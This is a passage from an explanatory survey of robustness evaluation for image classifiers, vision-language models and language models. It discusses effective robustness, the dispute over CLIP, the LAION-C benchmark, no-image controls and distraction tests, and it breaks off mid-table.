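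With the classes matched, the tester runs many models on both test sets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) did this with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. On many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in OOD accuracy (R² = 0.996). The line was not the diagonal on which the two accuracies are equal. On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, changing a model's settings, its training time or the amount of training data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it.

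The fit is much better when both axes use a stretched scale. Near 100%, one point of accuracy means much more than it does in the middle: going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes them. The logit function, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), spreads out the ends of the scale accordingly, and its inverse, expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the result back to an accuracy. (Miller and colleagues mostly used the probit, a similar function based on the normal distribution.) The prediction for a model *f* is then

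$$\text{predicted OOD accuracy} = \text{expit}\bigl(w \cdot \text{logit}(\text{ID accuracy}) + b\bigr)$$

and the residual is its effective robustness:

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{actual OOD accuracy} - \text{predicted OOD accuracy}$$

The tester finds *w* and *b* by linear regression over a set of baseline models, often models trained only on ImageNet.

Suppose, hypothetically, that w = 1 and b = −0.6. A model with 76% ID accuracy has a logit of 1.153. Subtracting 0.6 gives 0.553, which expit converts to a predicted OOD accuracy of 63.5%. If the model scores 70%, its effective robustness is 6.5 points. A second model scores 90% on the ID test and 82% on the OOD test. It classifies more shifted images correctly than the first, but its effective robustness is −1.2 points because the baseline predicts 83.2%. As with RoBERTa on HANS, the more accurate model is the better choice for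 a user who wants the fewest mistakes.

Effective robustness can also rise when a model gets worse. Fang and colleagues found that some changes to CLIP's prompts raised effective robustness only because they lowered accuracy, and that mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Suppose a model on the invented baseline, with accuracies of 76% on ID data and 63.5% on shifted data, guesses at random on half of the images. Among 1,000 classes the guesses are almost always wrong, so the accuracies fall to about 38% and 31.8%. The baseline predicts a shifted accuracy of only 25.2% for a model with 38% ID accuracy, so the model's effective robustness rises from zero to 6.6 points. Testers should therefore publish both accuracies alongside effective robustness and be wary of comparing models whose ID accuracies are far apart.

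### When the straight line fails

Effective robustness, a model's distance from the line fitted to ID and OOD accuracies, is of little use when ID accuracy does not predict OOD accuracy. Camelyon17 is an example. It is a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and the model must classify each image by whether it contains a tumour. The OOD test uses images from a hospital absent from the training data, with its own staining and imaging methods. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, Miller and colleagues found OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

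A scatter plot usually shows when a single straight line fits the results poorly. On Camelyon17, the points form a tall cloud. On iWildCam, a set of animal photographs from automatic cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet follow one line and models trained from scratch follow another, so a single line would misdescribe both groups. The points for ImageNet-A follow a bend because of how its makers selected the images, so Shi and colleagues leave it out of their analysis. A low R² also indicates a poor linear fit. On CIFAR-10-C, which corrupts the small images of CIFAR-10 in the same way as ImageNet-C, R² is 0.990 for fog but 0.44 in a test with simple Gaussian noise.

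Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory of when to expect a line. There are two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and the inputs of each class scatter evenly around a centre, yμ, in *d* dimensions. The shift multiplies μ by α, multiplies the spread by γ, and moves the centres by a fixed amount in a random direction. For any linear classifier that does not depend on that direction, it is very likely that

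$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit. The error of the approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, because in a space with very many dimensions a random direction hardly ever lines up with the one the classifier uses.

The linear relationship can fail when any of these assumptions doesn't hold. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, while Gaussian noise adds the same amount of variation in every direction, so it changes the shape of the data's distribution as well as its spread. To test this explanation, Miller and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with noise that had the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The relationship can also fail if somebody chooses the direction of the shift after looking at the models, as in adversarial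 attacks on images. A model can also be well above the line if it learned something about the shift from additional training data.

Shi and colleagues suggest using effective robustness only when the fit is good enough, though they set no cut-off. Where the fit is poor, a tester can still report the two accuracies and how much they vary between training runs.

### The dispute over CLIP

Before 2021, despite years of work on training methods, almost no model did clearly better on naturally shifted data than its ImageNet accuracy predicted. CLIP's developers then reported that their zero-shot models shrank the gap between ImageNet and shifted-data accuracy by up to 75%. CLIP's accuracy fell about 6 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for earlier models.

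The advantage depended on using CLIP without fitting it to ImageNet. When the developers trained a classifier on CLIP's image vectors for ImageNet's training images, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. The developers did not claim to know where the robustness came from. One of their results suggested that it was limited. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, CLIP scored only 88%, worse than a simple statistical classifier working on raw pixels. They searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images like those digits.

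Fang and colleagues tested five possible explanations for CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language prompts at test time, and contrastive training, in which CLIP learns to tell matching image-text pairs from mismatched ones. Earlier experiments had ruled out size, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged.

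To isolate the effect of language, the researchers needed the same images with and without captions. They traced 463,622 of ImageNet's training images back to the photo-sharing site Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags. They then trained one set of models on the images with this text, in the manner of CLIP, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. On most of the shifts, both sets showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted data, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. These models were weak, with at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet when they learned from the recovered text alone, so this experiment could not by itself establish whether training with language improves robustness.

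In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues trained a model on only the images from YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP models trained on this collection show effective robustness. The researchers then taught their model ImageNet's classes using the 11% of images whose captions contained exactly one class name. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection. Its effective robustness was also similar to CLIP's, although it used no language model. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images alone produced little or no robustness, and changing the prompts did not help after accounting for lower accuracy. That left the distribution of the training images as the main cause. Language still helped indirectly, because captions let developers gather varied images without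 labelling them by hand.

Shi and colleagues then questioned whether there was a robustness gain at all. All of the earlier work had used ImageNet as the ID test, even for models that had never trained on it. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the ID test was drawn from YFCC.

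The reason is that a model tends to do worse on an ID test that does not match its training data. Suppose, using the same invented baseline, that two models both score 63.5% on the shifted images. The first was trained on ImageNet and scores 76% on ImageNet. The baseline predicts 63.5% on the shifted images for that score, so the model's effective robustness is zero. The second was trained on Flickr photographs and scores only 70% on ImageNet, for which the baseline predicts 56.2%. The remaining 7.3 points look like robustness, although the two models are equally good on the shifted images. If the ID test came from Flickr, the ImageNet model would probably look more robust instead.

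Their remedy is to use an ID test for each training source and fit a plane in place of the line:

$$\text{predicted OOD accuracy} = \text{expit}\bigl(w_1 \text{logit}(\text{ID}_1) + w_2 \text{logit}(\text{ID}_2) + b\bigr)$$

The web collections have no class labels, so the researchers built the extra ID tests by matching captions to ImageNet's class names. To fit the plane, they trained models on each source, on parts of each source and on mixtures of two. Adding a second ID test had the largest effect for LAION, a public collection of images and text from the web. On ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.216 with one ID test to 0.982 with two. Averaged over four shifted sets, the effective robustness of the LAION-trained models fell from 5.96 points to about 0, and that of the YFCC-trained models fell from 2.59 to 0.77.

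Larger downloaded models, which were not used in the fitting, followed the same pattern less closely. For CLIP models trained on LAION by the OpenCLIP project, the average fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, but 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R.

The method requires knowing what every model trained on, which rules out most commercial systems. Each additional training source also requires another ID test set and more models to fit the baseline. Shi and colleagues assume that the ID sets are fairly close to one another compared with the shifted sets, and they acknowledge that sets such as ImageNet-R may no longer be OOD for a model trained on the web. If LAION contains many drawings, a test set sampled from it probably contains some too, and recognising them will raise a model's ID score. CLIP could then have an effective robustness of zero and still be much better at recognising drawings than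 a model trained on ImageNet.

Partly for this reason, the two results are compatible. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) acknowledge the result with two ID tests but still measure robustness relative to ImageNet, because CLIP has a clear advantage there. They compared 16 zero-shot CLIP image encoders with less robust models of the same designs, using both effective robustness and the ratio of shifted accuracy to ImageNet accuracy. Zero-shot CLIP ranked first on both measures, and CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet ranked second. Models trained only on ImageNet, with or without captions, had no effective robustness and typically kept less than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted data. This ranking can help someone choose a classifier for varied images, but it does not show whether CLIP generalises to new kinds of image or has simply seen more kinds during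 training.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested that directly by removing drawings from the training data. Earlier work had removed only near-copies of the test images from LAION, which left other sketches in place, and found that CLIP still did well. By the paper's count, at least 6.4% of the images in that cleaned collection, around 11 million, were renditions such as drawings, paintings and graphics.

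They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, judging mainly by whether an image kept its fine texture. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort a version of LAION with about 200 million images, setting the threshold high enough that 98% of the images accepted in a validation set were classified correctly. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. Using the same classifiers, they found that several test sets also mixed natural images with renditions, and made cleaned versions of them. At least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R, for example, were natural.

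They then trained CLIP models from scratch on collections of equal size. The accuracies below are averages over the cleaned test sets.

| Training data (57 million images) | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |

When models were trained without renditions, their accuracy on most rendition sets fell to around 0.4 of its usual level. This ratio stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. The true effect may be slightly larger. If the filter was wrong about 2% of the time, around a million images in LAION-Natural were not clearly natural, and some of those could have been renditions.

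With ImageNet as the ID test, the model trained on LAION-Natural kept CLIP's usual effective robustness on ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A but lost much of it on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. Exposure to drawings therefore explains much of CLIP's success with drawings, but not its advantage on new photographs. Fang and colleagues were right that the training distribution matters most, but on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R its effect comes largely from training on the kinds of images that were supposed to be new to the model.

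### LAION-C: distortions made to be unfamiliar

ImageNet-C has the same problem. Blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web, so a model trained there has practised on them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, add that even before web-scale training, some methods for improving robustness turned out to work only because they altered training images in ways that resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. They designed six distortions strange enough to be rare even on the web:

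- Mosaic divides the image into tiles and replaces each with a different picture of similar colour.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short, bent vertical strokes.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the image sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid.
- Geometric Shapes covers the image with 150 to 1,000 overlapping figures.
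- Stickers pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs onto it.

Each distortion has five strengths, from nearly harmless to a level at which either people or a standard vision model can only guess. At the highest level of Stickers, the patches hide about 92% of the object. The images come from ImageNet's validation set. Because people can't choose quickly among 1,000 classes, Li and colleagues grouped 285 of them into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, with 273 images each. This gives 131,040 distorted images, enough for a 3-point difference between two models to be statistically significant. The researchers averaged a model's probabilities within each broad class, because adding them up would have favoured the broad classes that contain many more ImageNet classes than others.

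They made three checks that the images really are OOD for LAION. They first searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures with similar damage. The second check compared difficulty: their 58 vision models levelled off at high scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but scored lower and differed widely on LAION-C. The third used the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which runs two sets of images through an encoder and compares the means *m* and covariance matrices *C* of the resulting vectors:

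$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_1 - m_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\bigl(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1 C_2)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A larger FID means that the sets differ more. The FID was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

The second check is the weakest, since a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. The FID is better evidence, but it only ranks the two benchmarks, and no FID value marks where a set becomes OOD. The checks also treat LAION-C as a whole. One large vision model, EVA-G, scores 97.2% on Luminance Checkerboard, so either the model handles an unfamiliar distortion very well or patchy lighting is not so unfamiliar.

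Li and colleagues tested whether the distortions destroy the information needed to name the object by fine-tuning a large model on over 336,000 training images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, so the images contain much more usable information than the model had been using. They warn against treating such training as a way to improve robustness, since it makes the test's distortions familiar to the model.

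LAION-C also ranks models differently from ImageNet-C. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.66. Tau is the share of pairs of models that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so, ignoring ties, the tests put about 17% of pairs in opposite orders.

For the comparison with people, 19 students each classified 600 images in a dark room, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. High accuracy earned them a small bonus. The warm-up used other distortions to keep them from practising on the tested ones. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths.

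| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 |

ResNet-50, an older model trained only on ImageNet, scored 19.9% overall. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024, is now several generations old, so its column shows how a model from that time performed.

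Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers, whereas people were far ahead a few years earlier. The overall figures support this, but the models' lead comes from three distortions. On three others, Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched, EVA-G averages 57.7%, compared with 64.0% for the best people, and a related model, EVA02-L, roughly matches them at 63.3%. People beat every model at the highest strength of Vertical Lines. The human sample is also small. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so the best person on each distortion is the best of about six, and the overall human figure of 55.2% combines results from different people.

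The models' mistakes also differ from people's. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the share of images on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. If both are right 60% of the time, p_e is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so agreement on 70% of the images gives a κ of 0.375. The values they found mostly lay between about 0.15 and 0.45, well below the 1 that identical patterns of error would give and no higher than for older models. On Stickers, where the object has almost disappeared, they suspect that some models read the class from bits of background that remain visible, the same kind of shortcut as recognising a cow by the grass.

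## Testing models that answer questions about images

An image classifier picks one label, so a wrong label usually means that it misread the picture. A vision-language model can fail in more ways. Suppose a user shows it a bar chart and asks how many bars are above 50. The correct answer is five, but the model answers "four". The visual encoder may have merged two thin bars into one. The language model may have misread the question and counted the bars below 50, or it may have read everything correctly and miscounted. Vo treats encoding, reasoning and decoding as separate steps, but the tester sees only the final answer. To find out which step failed, the tester has to change one part of the input at a time.

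A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. For example, it may say that a banana in a photograph is yellow because bananas usually are. Before interpreting any score, the tester needs to know how many questions the model can answer from the text alone.

### Removing the image or changing the question

In the no-image control, models answer the same questions without the images. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) ran this control on four leading models from 2025 and six popular benchmarks, and found that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. In the most extreme case, a small text-only model trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark beat the leading vision-language models and radiologists on held-out questions.

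Lucky guesses inflate these figures. A model that scores 50% on four-option questions with the image and guesses at random without it keeps half of its accuracy, even though it learns nothing from the text. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models was right without the image on 46.1% of 4,751 questions, but guessing could account for much of that share. The share was 86.2% on yes/no questions, where five models guessing independently would reach 96.9% (1 − 0.5⁵), and 61.0% on multiple-choice questions, where they would reach 69.9%. The 17.5% on other open-ended questions is more informative because guesses rarely succeed there.

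The result also depends on how the tester removes the image. Asadi and colleagues found that models scored markedly lower when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess. When the prompt did not mention it, the models often described pictures they had not been given. Some models refuse to answer. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 spatial questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions, while three other models never refused. Accuracy scores count refusals and empty replies as wrong answers, even if the model could have guessed correctly, so testers should count both separately. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 78.9% of the questions without images and 38.4% of those with images, possibly because the test limited its output to 128 tokens.

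A model's score may stay the same without the image because the text gives the answer away or because the model can't do the task at all. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout. On another task, three models scored 0% both with and without images because they could not do it.

Some testers supply a blank image, which keeps the input in its usual form but can change the right answer. POPE is a set of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found that a model shown blank images answered "no" to nearly all of these questions. They treat this as the model's default when it has no visual evidence, but "no" is also the correct answer about a blank picture. Removing the image entirely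 can produce the same pattern. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the model LLaVA fell from 94% to 50% on a balanced yes/no test without the image because it answered "no" every time. It still scored 78% with much of the image blacked out, so hiding part of an image is a poor substitute for removing it.

The tester can also keep the image and change the question. If the new question has a different right answer, a model that ignores part of the wording will tend to repeat its old answer. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) compares ordinary questions with variants written directly from the same images. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored 40–69% on the ordinary questions but only 10–16% on the variants. The variants were probably just harder, since the models scored only 5–9% on the ordinary questions without images, which is too low for the text alone to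 explain their original scores. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, removes the question but keeps the image and answer options, which reveals items that a model can solve by picking the most likely option.

### Distorted images and the no-image floor

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) combined the no-image control with distortions like those in ImageNet-C. They used 49 kinds of change, 42 at three strengths and 7 that are either on or off, such as flipping the image, which gave 133 distorted settings. They tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main comparison covers the nine models that answered without writing out their reasoning first. They sampled 869 questions from MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark that depends heavily on perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which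 has ten-option questions on academic and professional subjects.

Upsampling, which enlarges an image by interpolation, reduced accuracy the most. At the highest setting, it lowered MMBench accuracy by about 31 points on average and by 34 for the worst-affected model. Elastic warping lowered accuracy by about 25 points, while the strongest JPEG compression lowered it by only 0.3 points for the Qwen models. Even the mildest glass blur, which looks harmless to a person, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, more than most of the other distortions did at full strength. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the models are sensitive to changes in spatial structure because their encoders split images into patches, but they did not test this.

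Glass blur did less harm to the Qwen models as it got stronger. They lost 7.0 points at the weakest level, 5.6 at the middle level and 4.1 at the strongest. Either the models respond to glass blur in an unusual way, or the levels do not capture what makes the distortion difficult. In both cases, testing only the strongest level could miss the largest drop.

Some of the other drops may overstate the models' fragility, because Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers even where altering the image could make them wrong. Flipping an image upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1, and mirroring it by 6.9. Mirroring swaps left and right, and inversion changes the colours that a question may ask about. Questions about image style had the largest average drop of any MMBench category.

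To compare distortions across benchmarks, Saxena and colleagues divide the loss of accuracy by the amount the image contributed in the first place:

$$\text{visual gain} = \text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_{\text{no image}}, \qquad \text{relative corruption error} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_{\text{distorted}}}{\text{visual gain}}$$

Their results for Qwen3-VL-4B under the strongest upsampling show why this matters:

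| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.4 | 31.5 |
| Accuracy with upsampling | 62.1 | 24.1 |
| Accuracy without the image | 40.2 | 24.4 |
| Drop from clean | 26.3 | 7.4 |
| Visual gain | 48.2 | 7.1 |
| Relative corruption error | 55% | 104% |

On MMMU-Pro, the images raised the model's score by only 7.1 points, and upsampling erased that entire gain, so the distorted images were no more useful than no images. On MMBench, the model lost many more points but kept almost half of the gain from the images. The smaller drop on MMMU-Pro therefore doesn't show that the model is more robust there. The no-image score is a better baseline than random guessing, which would give about 10% on ten-option questions, because it includes whatever the model can work out from the text.

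The ratio becomes unreliable when the visual gain is small. With 532 questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the true gain could easily be 5 or 10 points. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B scored above its clean score in 74% of the distorted settings. Saxena and colleagues take this as a sign that the model hardly uses the images. A clean score that was low by chance would also produce this result, because every drop is measured from it.

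As with RoBERTa on HANS, a larger drop can also reflect a higher starting score. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons at length before answering scored 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro images, against 35.2% for the version that answers directly. Under their worst distortions, the reasoning version fell 23.1 points and the direct version fell 9.0, which left them with almost the same scores, 26.9% and 26.2%.

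### Clear images with distracting details

In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added true but irrelevant information to images. Unlike distortions, these additions don't make the evidence harder to see. In one example, the model has to choose the group of cats that fits a detailed description. The edited image has a red oval labelled "Five Cats" around a wrong option. That option does contain five cats, but they don't fit the rest of the description.

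The researchers started with 800 questions from two mathematics benchmarks and MMMU, a broader academic benchmark. People designed the first 100 distractions, a language model wrote instructions for more, and an image model carried them out. Human reviewers checked every image and kept 506. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Sun and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with five versions of it that others had trained to reason at length. They also compared Qwen3-VL-8B with its own reasoning version. The table includes the most and least robust of the five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

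| Model | Clean accuracy | With distraction | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 73.7 | 92.1% |
| MMR1 (reasoning) | 83.4 | 75.3 | 90.3% |
| OpenVLThinker (reasoning) | 82.2 | 69.4 | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8 | 83.6 | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0 | 81.0 | 95.3% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 95.6% |

All six reasoning models kept a smaller share of their accuracy than their base models did, by an average of 5.0 points. Sun and colleagues also applied 20 ordinary corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to the same 506 images. The reasoning models did 1.3 points better than their base models on these corrupted images. Training a model to reason therefore seems to make it easier to distract while leaving its resistance to poor images about the same.

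The differences come from only a few questions. With distractions added, Qwen3-VL-8B lost about 6 correct answers and its reasoning version lost about 20. The agreement among six pairs is stronger evidence than any single pair, but five of them share a base model, so a lucky result for that model would affect all five. MMR1 also answered more of the questions with distractions correctly than its base model, even though it kept a smaller share of its original correct answers.

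Sun and colleagues then checked whether the models mentioned the distraction in their replies. GPT-5 did so in 53.4% of its wrong answers but only 9.1% of its right ones. This fits the idea that the distraction enters the reasoning and causes errors, though a model may also mention more of what is in the picture when it finds a question hard. Vision-R1, another of the five reasoning models, mentioned distractions exactly as often as its base model but lost 11.1 points, compared with 6.3 for the base model.

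Adding a label also covers part of the image and introduces new edges. Wani and colleagues separated these effects from the effect of the words' meaning by adding boxes of the same size, in the same position, with different contents. Empty boxes changed 4.3% of the answers given by Qwen3-VL-2B, boxes with random characters 6.4%, and boxes with text such as "Answer is B" 19.2%. Most of the effect therefore came from the meaning of the text. However, text containing an answer is closer to an attack than to an innocent distraction.

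### Natural hard cases and hardened models

Some images are hard for models even without editing. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on three kinds of hard image. The first kind had misleading text, either added by computer or physically attached to the object, as with the apple labelled "iPod". The second was ImageNet-A. The third kind came from an image generator. An algorithm searched for ordinary descriptions, such as animals stretching on a foggy day, that led the generator to produce pictures a classifier got wrong.

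The models included versions of CLIP hardened by training on images with tiny pixel changes chosen to fool them. These did about as well as ordinary CLIP on ImageNet but worse on natural hard cases, scoring 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs with misleading labels. Jia and colleagues conclude that training against artificial pixel changes does not help models with natural difficulties and can make them perform worse. The six hardened models were not matched to the four ordinary ones, so differences in size or design may explain part of the gap. Still, the result is a good reason to test a hardened model on unusual natural images as well as on the attacks it was trained to resist.

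The third set is only loosely "natural". Its pictures look natural, but the search kept descriptions that fooled a classifier at least 84% of the time. Ordinary CLIP's accuracy of 38.3% therefore partly reflects how the set was made.

Jia and colleagues also tested the models on finding objects in an image and answering questions about it. SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, was the most robust overall. For question answering, however, they tested SigLIP2 inside PaLiGemma2, which has a modern language model, and tested the CLIP encoders in an older system with a much simpler text network. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of SigLIP2's advantage on questions came from its image encoder. The choice of language model did affect robustness in BLIP-2, where versions with FLAN-T5 withstood misleading text and generated images better than the version with OPT.

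### When the answer stays the same

A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many of its individual answers change. Wani and colleagues made about 24 altered copies of each image by shifting, cropping, resizing or rotating it, or by overlaying text. Without the text overlays, accuracy fell by only about 0.4 points, but 5.4% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With overlays included, 37.6% of images had at least one copy that changed the model's answer. Like HELM's worst-case score, this figure depends on how many changes the tester tries. Larger models did not give more consistent answers. Qwen3-VL-4B was more accurate than the 2-billion-parameter version (65.4% against 61.7%), but its answer changed on 47.6% of images.

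Wani and colleagues also looked for changes inside the model when the answer stayed the same. They took the vector *e* from the model's last layer for an original image *x*, an altered copy *x′* and an unrelated image *z*, and compared the distances:

$$\text{relative drift} = \frac{\text{mean}\,[1-\cos(e(x),e(x'))]}{\text{mean}\,[1-\cos(e(x),e(z))]}$$

A value of 100% means the alteration moves the vector as far, on average, as swapping in an unrelated picture. Shifting, cropping, resizing and rotating gave values between 4% and 9%, while text overlays gave 78%. The 78% comes from vectors for freely written answers, so differences in wording contribute to it, and the average appears to include cases where the answer changed. Vectors taken before the model began its answer, which avoid the wording problem, also moved most under text overlays. Their average cosine similarity to the original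 was 0.87, compared with 0.99 for shifted images.

For someone who reads only the answer, this drift does no immediate harm. It may not even be a fault, because a model should register that a picture now contains the words "Answer is B". Drift matters if it makes the next answer less reliable, which the margin measures more directly:

$$\text{margin} = \log p(\text{chosen answer}) - \log p(\text{next most likely answer})$$

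If an alteration reduces the margin from 2 to 0.1, the chosen answer drops from about 7 times as likely as its rival to 1.1 times as likely. The user sees the same answer, but a slightly different crop could change it. Large drift is much less concerning when the margin is unchanged. Wani and colleagues describe their work as diagnostic and do not trace where in the model the drift begins. A more useful test for users would be to alter the same images a second time and check whether high drift the first time predicts which answers change.

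## Testing language models on reworded, reformatted and unfamiliar text

When testers modify a question for a language model, they have to check whether the correct answer is still the same, because changing even one word can change it. A slightly blurred photograph, by contrast, usually still shows the same object. Altering only the layout of a prompt leaves the correct answer the same. If testers reword the prompt, they need to check that the meaning is the same, and if they replace the numbers in a problem, they have to work out a new answer. Questions from a new source come with their own answers, but they may also be harder, which makes a drop in accuracy difficult to interpret.

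### New sources

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, applied effective robustness to text. They tested over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets in which a model reads a passage and answers a question about it. SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia articles, was the in-distribution test. The other 15 datasets drew on sources such as Reddit, the New York Times, Amazon reviews, film plots and medical articles. The score was F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If *P* is the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer, and *R* is the share of the reference's words that the model gave,

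$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For example, if the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "Paris, France", then P is 0.5, R is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

Awadalla and colleagues fitted the baseline to models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD. Nearly every model did worse on the other datasets than on SQuAD, and most were close to the baseline. The type of network, the number of parameters and two training methods designed to improve effective robustness all made little difference to it. Models used zero-shot or with examples in the prompt were well above the baseline. When they fine-tuned GPT-style models on more SQuAD examples, from 16 to 1,024, effective robustness fell.

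Models above the line did not necessarily give more correct answers on new text. The best model on SQuAD, which was fine-tuned, beat the best prompted model by more than 10 points there and did about as well as it on the other datasets. Shi and colleagues' objection about CLIP may also apply here. A zero-shot model has not been adapted to SQuAD, so a low SQuAD score may partly explain why it appears robust. The shifts also vary in kind. At least four of the 15 datasets take their passages from Wikipedia, as SQuAD does, so they differ from it mainly in how people wrote and collected the questions.

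BOSS, a benchmark by Yuan and colleagues (2023), covers more tasks. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists five: judging sentiment, detecting toxic text, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding names, and extracting answers from a passage. Each task has one large in-distribution dataset and three shifted ones. For sentiment, the in-distribution data are Amazon reviews. One of the shifted sets, DynaSent, contains examples designed to be hard for models trained on ordinary sentiment data, so a low score there may reflect difficulty as much as unfamiliarity. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports that, on BOSS, models with better in-distribution scores tended to be more robust, and fine-tuning could improve the robustness of models specialised in one field.

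Earlier comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning often used models of very different sizes. Si and colleagues, for example, compared GPT-3 with versions of RoBERTa that were hundreds of times smaller. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared the two approaches on the same models, seven sizes of OPT from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They gave each model 16 examples, either in the prompt or as training data. The examples came from RTE or MNLI, two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested the models on shifted data from HANS, where word overlap between sentences is misleading. The table shows which approach had the higher average accuracy on HANS, and by how many points.

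| Prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
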